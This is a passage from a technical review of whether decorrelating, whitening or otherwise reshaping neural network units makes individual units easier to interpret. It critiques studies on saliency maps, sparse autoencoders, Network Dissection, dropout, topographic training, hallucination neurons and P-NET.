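Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the maps on MNIST handwritten digits by removing the pixels with the highest saliency first and tracking accuracy. If a map ranks the most important pixels highest, accuracy should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. The area was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for an earlier method that uses masking without whitening, and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. The last two figures suggest that whitening helps. However, each curve comes from a different network, and a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels would also lose accuracy quickly, regardless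 of the quality of its map. Testing each network with random pixels removed would have helped to rule this out.

They also trained a network with whitening alone. On CIFAR-10 it reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training and 95.1% for SaliencyDecor. They don't report the quality of its saliency maps, so the experiment doesn't show whether whitening alone improves them.

Even a perfect result on gradient-based saliency maps would not show that individual units mix concepts less than before. These maps depend only on how the output responds to the input. Rotating a hidden layer changes what each unit represents, but if the next layer's weights undo the rotation, that response and the maps stay the same.

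### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable carries no information about the answer by itself but helps a model to cancel noise in another variable. Suppose the answer y is either 1 or −1, and a model receives two inputs:

x₁ = y + noise

x₂ = the same noise

The best model gives x₂ a weight of −1 because y equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, even though x₂ alone does not help predict y. An explanation based on the weights would make x₂ look as important as x₁.

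Whitening the inputs removes the correlation that causes this error, but it also moves some of the signal into the input that had none. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whitening on a noisier version of the example, in which the noise in the two inputs has a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 1. Before whitening, the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −0.8 for every 1 on x₁. After ZCA whitening, the second input still has a weight of about −0.37 for every 1 on the first, but it has become −0.30x₁ + 1.18x₂, which contains information about the answer.

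Clark and colleagues found that none of the four whitening transformations they tried removed the suppressor's weight. Only a related technique, partial regression, did. It replaces each input with the part that the others can't predict, which doesn't guarantee that the results are uncorrelated. Here it turns x₁ into x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is already the best combination of the two inputs. They add that this result doesn't extend beyond two dimensions.

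They then tested 16 explanation methods on 8-by-8-pixel images of small block shapes against smoothed noise. Because they had placed the shapes, they knew which pixels should count as important. Whitening the images generally made the explanations more localised and more accurate. ZCA and two closely related transformations gave results close to those for uncorrelated backgrounds, while partial regression, which had worked best in two dimensions, was among the least effective. The benefit varied between explanation methods, and Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no "fundamental protection" against suppressors. They expect it to fail when the data contain more underlying signals than variables, because it must then mix relevant signals with irrelevant ones.

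These experiments whitened and scored pixels, so their results don't transfer directly to hidden units, but the two-variable example does. If x₁ and x₂ are two hidden units and y is a concept, a linear probe will give x₂ a large weight even though it doesn't respond to the concept. Ranking units by probe weight would therefore mislabel x₂. Whitening the layer would not fix the label, because the new unit would mix the two old ones.

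### Whitened sparse autoencoders

Whitening has the best record on single-unit tests when it is used with sparse autoencoders. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) collected activations from one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, applied PCA whitening, and trained autoencoders on the whitened activations. They reversed the whitening before measuring reconstruction error so that they could measure it against the model's original activations.

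Some of the autoencoders used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and others kept only the most active latents for each input (top-k). The table gives average scores without and with whitening, and higher is better in every row.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-k | Top-k, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe using one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious cue by ablating latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
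| Ablation affects only the intended class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserving the model's word predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

The first row is the most relevant to single units. Each of 35 yes-or-no tasks had a probe that could use only one latent, and whitening raised the probes' average accuracy by more than five points in both designs. The two ablation measures improved significantly only for ReLU autoencoders. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% gain on the second measure, but the starting score was close to zero. ReLU autoencoders with whitening still scored below top-k autoencoders without it on both measures. Whitening made reconstruction slightly worse throughout, possibly because it gives noisy directions the same weight as informative ones.

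Whitening probably helps here because a sparsity constraint follows it. In their two-dimensional simulation, the sparsest directions often differed from the true ones before whitening but matched them afterwards. Whitening leaves the rotation undetermined, and the sparsity constraint determines it, as labels do in concept whitening and the search for independence does in ICA.

As with OrtSAE, though, the language model's own units don't change, so labels for them are no more reliable than before.

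## Other training changes that alter how units share information

Some training changes alter how units share information without penalising correlation or whitening a layer, so they test decorrelation indirectly. If correlation makes units hard to interpret, they should become harder to interpret when training raises it and easier when training lowers it. The evidence doesn't fit that pattern well. Much of it also comes from image studies in 2017 and 2018 that mostly used AlexNet, a network design from 2012. These studies show what training can do to units but are a weak guide to current models.

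### Rotating a trained layer

The older image studies rely on Network Dissection, which labels a unit by the overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) between the image regions where it is most active and the regions people have annotated with a concept. Bau and colleagues ran it on Broden, an image dataset annotated with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. They calculated each IoU over all images annotated for that type of concept, not just the images that activated the unit most.

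A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that label at least one unit. Ten units that all detect dogs add only one to the score.

A unit's active region and a concept with the same total area pass the IoU threshold of 0.04 if they share only about 8% of that area. If each covers 0.5% of the images, this overlap is still about 15 times what chance would produce.

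Among the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that raters found interpretable, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

Bau and colleagues then tested whether AlexNet's units are easier to label than arbitrary directions in the same layer. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in a network trained to recognise scenes. The next layer can undo a rotation exactly, so the network can give the same answers as before. But the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and the loss grew with the size of the rotation.

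In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze AlexNet's early layers and retrained the later ones from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both networks lost many detectors.

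These results are strong evidence that training aligned AlexNet's concepts with its units, and that accuracy does not measure this alignment. A whitening method that applies an arbitrary rotation could therefore remove most of a layer's interpretable units without affecting task performance.

However, the rotation test doesn't isolate the effect of correlation. Rotating a whitened layer leaves every correlation at zero, but rotating an ordinary layer can strengthen or weaken correlations. For example, rotating two uncorrelated units with variances of 1 and 4 by 45 degrees gives two units with a correlation of −0.6. If the units start with equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, the same rotation makes them uncorrelated. Bau and colleagues don't report how the correlations changed, so the loss of detectors can't be attributed to stronger or weaker correlation.

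Random directions also affect the network's answers less than units do. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed AlexNet's units one at a time and measured accuracy separately for each of 365 types of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead, the worst-affected classes lost less accuracy. This comparison is important because the largest of 365 changes will often be large by chance.

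Adding units to a layer can also increase the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and found many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no further significant gain. This fits the theory that concepts share units when a layer has fewer units than concepts, but the researchers also replaced the wider network's fully connected layers with a simple average, which could have contributed to the increase.

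### Batch normalisation

Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet's convolutional layers substantially lowered the number of unique detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units did less damage to the worst-affected classes in a network with batch normalisation, which suggests that each unit carried less information specific to one class.

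Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" each layer's activations, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. If so, this would be evidence that decorrelation makes units harder to interpret. But batch normalisation doesn't whiten a layer. For each unit, it computes:

new activation = γ × (activation − mean) ÷ standard deviation + β

The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, and the network learns γ and β for each unit. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the method, explains that full whitening would require a lot of computation and would not be differentiable everywhere. The method therefore standardises each unit independently, which leaves the strength of the correlations between units unchanged. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* was an attempt to add decorrelation.

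In the DeCov example, where unit 1 outputs A and unit 2 outputs A + B, batch normalisation leaves the correlation at 0.71. With γ set to 1, it scales both variances to 1, which raises the covariance from 0.25 to 0.71 and the DeCov penalty from 1/16 to 1/2.

Networks trained with batch normalisation could still end up with less correlated units, because normalising activations changes what the weights learn. Bau and colleagues don't report the correlations, so their explanation remains a conjecture. Another possible explanation is that batch normalisation changes how often units are active, since it centres each unit before adding β. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, monosemantic units tended to have strongly negative biases. Batch normalisation may make such biases harder to learn, but this is also a conjecture.

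Batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, but a network that uses it can still have many. ResNet uses it throughout and had the largest number of unique detectors of any architecture that Bau and colleagues tested. ResNet is also deeper than AlexNet and has many more units in its last convolutional layer, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalisation.

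### Dropout

Dropout switches off random units during training, so later layers can't depend on any particular unit being available. Top-k gating, which did best in the TinyStories experiment, switches off the least active units instead.

Studies of dropout appear to disagree about whether it makes units easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet without dropout, which the ordinary version used only in its fully connected layers, after the convolutional ones. The last convolutional layer had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors than in the ordinary network. They trained only one network without dropout, but three retrained copies of the ordinary network had similar numbers of detectors, so chance is a less likely explanation.

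Zhou and colleagues kept dropout in the fully connected layers and added it to the last convolutional layer, where it removed a random half of the channels for each training batch. Accuracy fell by 2%, and Network Dissection identified far fewer interpretable units in that layer. Removing a single unit there also did much less damage to the worst-affected class. In the previous layer, the damage increased, which they interpret as compensation.

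In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) measured redundancy directly in networks with two hidden layers of ten units each. They defined redundancy as information about the next layer that either of two units provides alone, and synergy as information that only the two together provide. The tasks were to copy the first of two input bits (COPY) and to report whether the bits differed (XOR). For both tasks, dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers across 20 networks.

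A network trained on COPY with dropout could lose more than half of its units before performance suffered, so ablating one unit would reveal little about whether it carried the answer. But networks trained on XOR with dropout were still sensitive to the loss of synergistic units.

Units can be highly redundant in this sense without being correlated. Suppose one unit encodes concept A, another encodes an independent concept B, and the next layer records both. If each concept is present half the time, each unit provides one bit about the next layer. Both formulas that Proca and colleagues used would give one bit of redundancy, even though the units are uncorrelated and provide different information. This is less of a worry for COPY, where only one input bit matters.

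Their result also seems to conflict with Cogswell and colleagues' observation that dropout reduced the total covariance between units. Both could be right, because covariance falls when activations shrink, even if the units still share as much information.

Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, used dropout because they wanted more reproducible explanations. In their networks, every hidden unit stands for a known protein or gene, and two units connect only where biological databases record a regulatory relationship, so each unit's label comes from the wiring. Researchers use the network to learn how important each unit is, which Fortelny and Bock calculate from the trained weights.

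They first simulated a network in which two hidden units were interchangeable. Across repeated training runs, the two units' importance scores had a correlation of −0.79, so when one unit scored higher, the other usually scored lower. With dropout on the hidden units, the correlation was 0.99.

The benefit also appeared on real data, in a network that used gene activity to predict whether a T cell's receptor had been stimulated. With 10% dropout, the median correlation of importance scores between training runs rose from 0.737 to 0.912, while the median AUC barely changed, from 0.984 to 0.982. The 10% rate also gave the strongest enrichment for genes and proteins with a known role in the pathway, so the scores may have become more accurate as well as more repeatable. But Fortelny and Bock cite this enrichment to support their choice of rate, so it is not an independent check.

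A short calculation explains why dropout spreads credit. Suppose that two units both output x, and that the next unit should output x too. Its weights on them are *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* = 1. Dropout removes each unit independently with probability p and divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, so the output is correct on average but varies. The expected squared error is:

x² × (a² + b²) × p ÷ (1 − p)

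With dropout at p = 0.5, relying on one unit gives an error of x². Splitting the weight evenly between two identical units halves that error, and splitting it among four reduces it to a quarter. Dropout therefore favours sharing weight equally among existing copies, as an L2 penalty on a probe does. It also favours creating more copies.

That accounts for the more stable importance scores in Fortelny and Bock's networks and the greater redundancy in Proca and colleagues'. It explains only part of what happened in AlexNet, because copying a good dog detector doesn't make it any less interpretable. But AlexNet's layer has a fixed number of units, so if each concept takes up several of them, units may have to represent several concepts each. This would reduce both the number of interpretable units and the damage from removing any one unit.

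| Study | Units that dropout removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Those in later, fully connected layers | More object detectors in the last convolutional layer |
| Zhou and colleagues | Those in the last convolutional layer as well | Far fewer interpretable units in that layer |
| Proca and colleagues | Those in the two small hidden layers | More redundancy in those layers |
| Fortelny and Bock | Hidden units with labels fixed in advance | More reproducible importance scores |

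Differences in where dropout was applied and which outcome was measured explain most of the apparent disagreement. Dropout in a later layer doesn't remove the convolutional units, so it doesn't directly reward copying them. It may even lead them to represent objects more explicitly, because the later layers can't rely on elaborate combinations, though Bau and colleagues didn't test this.

In Fortelny and Bock's networks, dropout could make importance scores more reproducible without making the units' labels worse, because the wiring had already determined the labels. When two units are interchangeable, giving them equal credit every time is more accurate than choosing one at random, but it still doesn't show which of the corresponding proteins a real cell relies on. The next section returns to this problem with repeated training of P-NET, another network built from biological knowledge.

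### Training units to act in groups

Some methods make units more alike on purpose. Gao, Ascoli and Zhao (2019), in *BEAN*, took inspiration from groups of neurons in the brain that connect strongly and fire together. Their penalty is the average, over all inputs and all pairs of units i and j in a layer, of:

shared wiring of i and j × (activation of i − activation of j)²

Shared wiring measures how strongly both units connect to the same units in the next layer:

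shared wiring = average over next-layer units k of |tanh(w_ik)| × |tanh(w_jk)|

Here w_ik is the weight from unit i to next-layer unit k, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. Two units that feed the same next-layer unit can lower the penalty by becoming active on the same inputs or by weakening one of their connections to it. A stricter version, BEAN-2, requires two strong connections in common.

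Gao and colleagues applied BEAN to small image classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. In the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, the units in the last hidden layer split into ten groups. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when each unit is much nearer to its own group than to any other. The score was about 0.9 with BEAN and about 0.5 without it. Some increase was to be expected, because the score is based on the units' outgoing weights, which the penalty acts on directly.

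The ablation test is more informative. Gao and colleagues grouped the units of a digit classifier by the digit that activated them most, then removed one group at a time. In the ordinary network, the group removed had no clear link to which digits the network then recognized less well. With BEAN, and especially BEAN-2, removing a group mainly worsened recognition of that group's digit.

Units can be interpretable even when they are correlated. If 20 units all respond only to sevens, they correlate strongly, and "seven" is an accurate label for each of them. However, a probe can't determine which of the 20 deserves the credit, and removing one may not change the network's output. A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by treating the group as one object.

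This is an easy example, however, because the layer feeds directly into ten outputs and so would be expected to organise around ten classes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on earlier layers is unclear. They also do not report correlations between activations, and they use "neuron correlation" to mean shared wiring.

BEAN also improved generalisation when training data were scarce. With one training image per digit, it raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 54.8%, while dropout reached 40.1%. DeCov, which decorrelates hidden units, had also reduced overfitting. If methods that change correlation in opposite directions can both improve generalisation, better accuracy is poor evidence of how either method affects individual units.

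### Topographic training

Topographic training places a layer's units on an imaginary two-dimensional sheet and encourages neighbours to be similar, as they often are in the brain. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) introduced a version called TopoLoss. It treats the units' incoming weights as a stack of images, one for each input, and blurs each one. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between each image and its blurred copy, averaged over the stack. A smooth image changes little when blurred, so minimising the loss makes neighbouring units' weights alike.

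Deb and colleagues measure the result as smoothness, the difference between the highest and lowest correlations in a plot of correlation against distance on the sheet. They also measure effective dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations substantially vary. With λ for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the formula is:

effective dimensionality = (sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²)

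Effective dimensionality is closely related to the correlation between units. For n units with equal variances, it simplifies to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average squared correlation). In a layer of 100 such units, a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair would reduce it from 100 to about 50.

Deb and colleagues found that smoother layers had lower effective dimensionality in both vision and language models, but that effective dimensionality was not significantly related to the models' performance. Topographic training therefore probably makes activations more correlated overall, although unequal variances could also explain the lower dimensionality.

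If higher correlation made units more polysemantic, topographic training should do so too. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested its effect on a vision transformer with 100 image classes. The paper, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls its penalty TopoLoss but uses a different formula and credits the method to other researchers. The formula is:

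α × sum over neighbouring units of ‖w_i − w_j‖²

w_i holds the incoming weights of unit i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Halving all the weights cuts this penalty to a quarter, whereas the cosine similarity in TopoNets would not change. The results therefore may not apply to TopoNets.

Ranka and colleagues trained three networks with different random seeds at each of three strengths. They scored each unit by how unevenly its activity was spread over the classes, from 0 for equal activity on all classes to 1 for activity on only one. They also used activation patching, which copies the activations of chosen units from one image into the network's processing of another. For each of 20 classes, they patched the 16 units that the class activated most and divided the change in the network's output by the change from patching 16 random units.

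| Penalty strength α | Accuracy | Monosemanticity score | Patching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 0.234 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 0.235 | 2.27 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 0.236 | 2.79 |

The monosemanticity score barely changed, although the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance fell from 167 to 142. The score varied by only about 0.002 between seeds, so this null result is fairly precise. It suggests that a layer's units can become more correlated without becoming less selective.

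But the score counts only the 100 image classes as concepts, so it could miss a change in how units respond to textures or parts of objects. The penalty also acts on the attention layers' output weights. These layers add their outputs to a running sum without applying a unit-by-unit activation function, so by Elhage and colleagues' argument there was already little reason for those units to align with concepts.

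The patching result is promising but less secure. Ranka and colleagues call the 16 units a topographic cluster, but they selected them by activation, not position, and the units are only slightly closer together than chance would predict. Even at the strongest setting, the average distance between these units was 9.95 grid steps, compared with 10.60 without the penalty and 10.62 for random units.

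They report p < 0.0001 for the increase in the patching ratio, but that test treats 60 combinations of class and seed as independent, and classes tested in the same network are not. Comparing the three seeds gives p = 0.082. All three networks with the strong penalty had ratios of at least 2.53, so the increase may well be real, but three seeds are too few to establish its size. In a smaller transformer, the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

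Ranka and colleagues also report that a sparse autoencoder needed about 11% fewer active latents per image patch after strong topographic training. They acknowledge that lower accuracy could explain part of this drop. The reported averages, which are above 1,100 active latents, are also hard to reconcile with the top-k autoencoder they describe, which should allow at most 32.

### Choosing which words may overlap

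Sharing units may help a network use correlated concepts, but it may also make important concepts harder to interpret. *SAFR* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) tried to control this sharing while training a single-layer transformer to classify short texts as positive or negative. An added masking layer learns which words matter for the answer, and attention weights indicate which words are related. The training loss penalises overlap between an important word's hidden representation and those of other words, and rewards overlap between the representations of related words.

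Overlap here is the squared dot product between two words' activation vectors. Like the feature-decorrelation score used for DecPO, it compares inputs instead of units, so the method does not directly encourage each unit to represent one concept.

Chang and colleagues evaluated SAFR by ranking words by how little their representations overlapped with others. They then deleted the top 30% and measured the loss of accuracy. A large loss means that the top-ranked words were important for classification. The table gives the loss in percentage points on two collections of film reviews.

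| Model | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | −3.15 | 3.96 |
| Masking layer only | 9.26 | 14.37 |
| Masking layer and both overlap terms | 18.24 | 27.04 |

The masking layer alone produced about half of the improvement. On SST-2, adding only the penalty on overlap raised the loss of accuracy to 16.12 points, while adding only the reward for overlap raised it to 10.12. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the remaining improvement, and there is little evidence that letting related words share units helped. Small differences may also be noise, since deleting a random 30% of the words raised SAFR's accuracy on SST-2 from 72.96% to 75.30%.

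SAFR may produce a better ranking of important words, but Chang and colleagues did not test whether a person could label its units more accurately.

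## Observations: correlated units make the choice of neurons unstable

Networks trained without any attempt to change how their units correlate provide another kind of evidence. A researcher can select the units that seem to matter for a concept, repeat the selection with different data or a different method, and count how many units are selected both times. The number is often low, as we would expect if correlation makes it hard to tell which individual units matter.

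### Why a sparse probe keeps one of two copies

When two units are exact copies, like the two pet detectors without the bear, a linear probe with an L2 penalty splits the weight evenly between them. With an L1 penalty, the split depends on the fitting procedure. Software that starts from zero and adjusts one weight at a time puts all the weight on the copy it reaches first, because adding weight to the other copy then can't reduce the penalized loss any further.

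Real units are rarely exact copies, but near-copies cause almost the same trouble. Take two units with variance 1 and correlation r, whose covariances with the concept in some sample are c₁ and c₂. If a least-squares probe gives both units positive weights, the weights differ by:

with an L1 penalty: (c₁ − c₂) ÷ (1 − r)

with an L2 penalty of strength λ: (c₁ − c₂) ÷ (1 − r + λ)

At a correlation of 0.98, the L1 probe multiplies a chance difference between the covariances by 50. If the multiplied difference would push the smaller weight below zero, the probe sets that weight to zero and the unit drops out of the selection. The L2 probe never multiplies the difference by more than 1/λ, however similar the units are.

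The next table gives the weights for two samples that differ only in which unit has the slightly higher covariance. The penalty strength is 0.1 for L1 and 0.5 for L2.

| Covariances with the concept | L1 weights | L2 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.49 | 0.40 and 0 | 0.21 and 0.19 |
| 0.49 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.40 | 0.19 and 0.21 |

A researcher who used the L1 probe on both samples would report two different neurons for the same concept.

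Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used both penalties at once, a combination known as the elastic net:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (sum of absolute weights) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The L2 term keeps the other members of a correlated group from dropping out. To check the resulting rankings, Durrani and colleagues trained a probe on all of BERT's layers, then kept only the top 20% of units and set the rest to zero. The probe labelled the part of speech correctly for 90.2% of words with the top units and 28.5% with a random 20%. On a harder task, labelling each word's role in the syntax of its sentence, it scored 75.1% with the top units and 71.1% with random ones. They attribute the high random score to redundancy. If a random fifth of the units does nearly as well as the chosen fifth, the list of chosen units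 is weak evidence of where the model stores its syntax.

### Five checks on the hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons*, a 2025 paper, reported that a tiny fraction of the units in large language models predicts and influences hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection of such units in two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

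Cavus and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from the web). The model answered each question ten times. They labelled a question "faithful" if all ten answers matched the reference and "hallucinated" if none did, and dropped the rest. They then measured how much each of the model's 348,160 feedforward units, across 34 layers, contributed to its layer's output, and trained an L1 probe on these measurements to tell the two groups apart. The units with non-zero weights were the hallucination neurons. The "hallucinated" label is crude because a refusal counts as an incorrect answer, so the label also covers questions the model declined to answer all ten times.

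In Gemma, detection with only four to nine units gave an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. The figures for MedGemma were somewhat lower. Cavus and colleagues say they exceeded the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare a gain in AUC with a gain in accuracy, and the two gains come from different models.

They then applied five checks, each with its own warning sign:

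| Check | What it measures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Share of selected units that correlate above 0.7 (positively or negatively) with an unselected unit | More than about 30% |
| Resampling | Average Jaccard similarity between the units selected from at least five resampled training sets | Below 0.7 |
| L1 against L2 | Share of selected units that are also among the top units of an L2 probe | Below 50% |
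| Intervention | Effect of switching the units off, compared with random units from the same layers | No numerical threshold |
| Other data and models | Jaccard similarity between selections from different datasets or models | At or near zero |

Cavus and colleagues ran the first three checks on Gemma only, and it failed them on every collection.

| Questions | Units selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected unit | Jaccard similarity after resampling | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
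|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

(The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run of the experiment, which selected ten units instead of nine.)

Of the 22 selected units, 19 had at least one strongly correlated partner outside the selection. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of a unit's variance unshared, so some of these partners may be far from copies, but the strongest correlation was 0.973. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen units have such a partner. If most do, the problem affects any sparse selection of units in this model, not just the selection for hallucination.

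The resampling result is weaker evidence of instability than it first appears. If both runs select ten units, a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 means that they share about six, whereas two random sets of ten from 348,160 would almost never share any. Resampling with replacement also leaves out about 37% of the examples each time, which could change the selection even if the units were uncorrelated.

Groups of correlated units should produce this disagreement between L1 and L2 probes. Suppose ten near-copies share a total weight of 1. An L2 probe gives each about 0.1, so a lone unit with a weight of 0.2 outranks them all. An L1 probe may instead give one of the ten the highest weight of any unit. The low overlap is therefore good evidence that such groups exist, but it doesn't show that the L2 ranking is correct.

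### A small effect on the answers

For the intervention check, Cavus and colleagues set the selected units' activations to zero or doubled them, then measured the model's accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected units at zero | Selected units doubled | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

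Suppressing the selected units lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma (p < 0.001) and 0.9 points in MedGemma (p = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues conclude that these small effects go beyond those of suppressing random units, but the p-values come from comparisons with the unchanged model, not with the random baseline. Suppressing random units lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a change twice as large as the one from suppressing the selected units.

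The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because switching off units that cause false answers should make a model more accurate. Instead, accuracy fell both when the units were switched off and when their activity was doubled. Any general disturbance to the model could have this effect. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the intervention harms the model's other abilities, and they call that test the most important follow-up.

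### Why detection can succeed when localisation fails

The units selected for different collections overlapped only partly. In Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four selected units, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three of the units selected in Gemma for TriviaQA were also selected in MedGemma for BioASQ. One of these three, unit 4146 in layer 16, was also among the four that TriviaQA and BioASQ shared in Gemma, which makes it the best candidate for closer study.

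But the probes transferred even when the selected units differed. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although the two datasets had no selected units in common. Its balanced accuracy was only 54%, so it ranked the answers well, but its threshold for classifying an answer as a hallucination did not transfer.

A simple model shows how both results can hold. Suppose 50 units each carry the same signal plus independent noise, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.7. A single unit then has a correlation of 0.84 with the signal, and the average of any eight has a correlation of 0.97. The more than 500 million ways to choose eight units from 50 all work equally well. Two researchers who each chose eight at random would both have an excellent detector, but the Jaccard similarity between their sets would be only about 0.09.

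Finding one set of units that predicts a concept accurately is enough to show that the concept can be detected. To show that it is localised in those units, researchers must also test other sets and find that they predict it less accurately.

### When the probe and the ranking are both in question

Researchers often judge a ranking of units by training a probe on the top few and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that high accuracy could come from a good ranking or just from a good probe. They tested three ways of ranking the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT:

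- Linear ranks units by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- Gaussian starts with the single most informative unit and keeps adding whichever unit helps most, using a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations.
- Probeless uses no probe, and ranks each unit by how much its average activation differs between, say, past-tense and present-tense words.

They then gave each ranking to both the linear and the Gaussian probe, along with reversed and random rankings. In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, every proper ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse. In the rest, one of the probes could do better with random or even reversed units than the other did with its own top units. Anyone who compared the two methods in the usual way would have concluded that the first probe had the better ranking.

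Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. It did relatively well even when Antverg and Belinkov assigned labels to words at random, so that it could only learn them by memorising. Its ranking was still useful for small sets of units, where the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

Correlated units probably add to the disagreement between rankings, because the methods treat copies of a unit differently. Probeless scores units one at a time, so two copies get the same rank. Gaussian leaves out the second copy because it adds nothing to the first. Linear may keep one or both, depending on the penalty. Antverg and Belinkov didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that Probeless was the most consistent across languages and Gaussian the least. For grammatical number, the top 100 Probeless units for Spanish and French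 shared 70 units, compared with 13 expected by chance.

They also tested which ranking finds units that the model uses. They shifted the activations of the top units towards their average for a different value of the attribute, and counted how often the model's predicted word changed in that attribute alone, for example from "sleeps" to "slept". For Spanish number in layer 12, this happened for 40% of words with the top 80 units from Probeless, 23% with the top 150 from Linear and 16% with the top 140 from Gaussian. Probeless usually came last in the probing tests, so a unit's usefulness for probing is a poor guide to its role in the model.

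However, the comparison favours Probeless. The size of each shift depends on the difference between the unit's two averages, and Probeless selects the units where that difference is largest, so it changes the layer more for the same number of units.

### Retraining the network itself

So far the network has stayed the same while the data or the method changed. Retraining the network is a harder test, and it normally requires matching each unit to a counterpart in the new network. P-NET doesn't need this matching because each hidden unit has a fixed biological identity, as in the knowledge-primed networks of Fortelny and Bock. Its six layers represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, and it learns from the mutations of 1,013 patients to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread.

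In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. All the retrained networks predicted about as well as the published one. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a considerable number did not, and in layers 5 and 6 the published network's top unit ranked second across the retrained networks. DTox, another biology-inspired model, was far less stable. The correlation between the importance scores of two training runs ranged from 0.98 down to −0.98, so some pairs of runs ranked the units in nearly opposite orders.

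Esser-Skala and Fortelny explain that random starting weights can lead a network to rely on any of several informative inputs. This resembles an L1 probe's choice between duplicate units. However, the paper doesn't report the correlations between hidden units, so it is unclear how much of the instability comes from those correlations.

Control experiments with P-NET show that a stable importance score can be wrong. Shuffling the patients' outcomes left the network with nothing real to learn, and it performed at about chance on new patients. Its importance scores were still reproducible across 51 networks and correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the real data. Units that lie on many paths through the network tend to score highly whatever the data contain.

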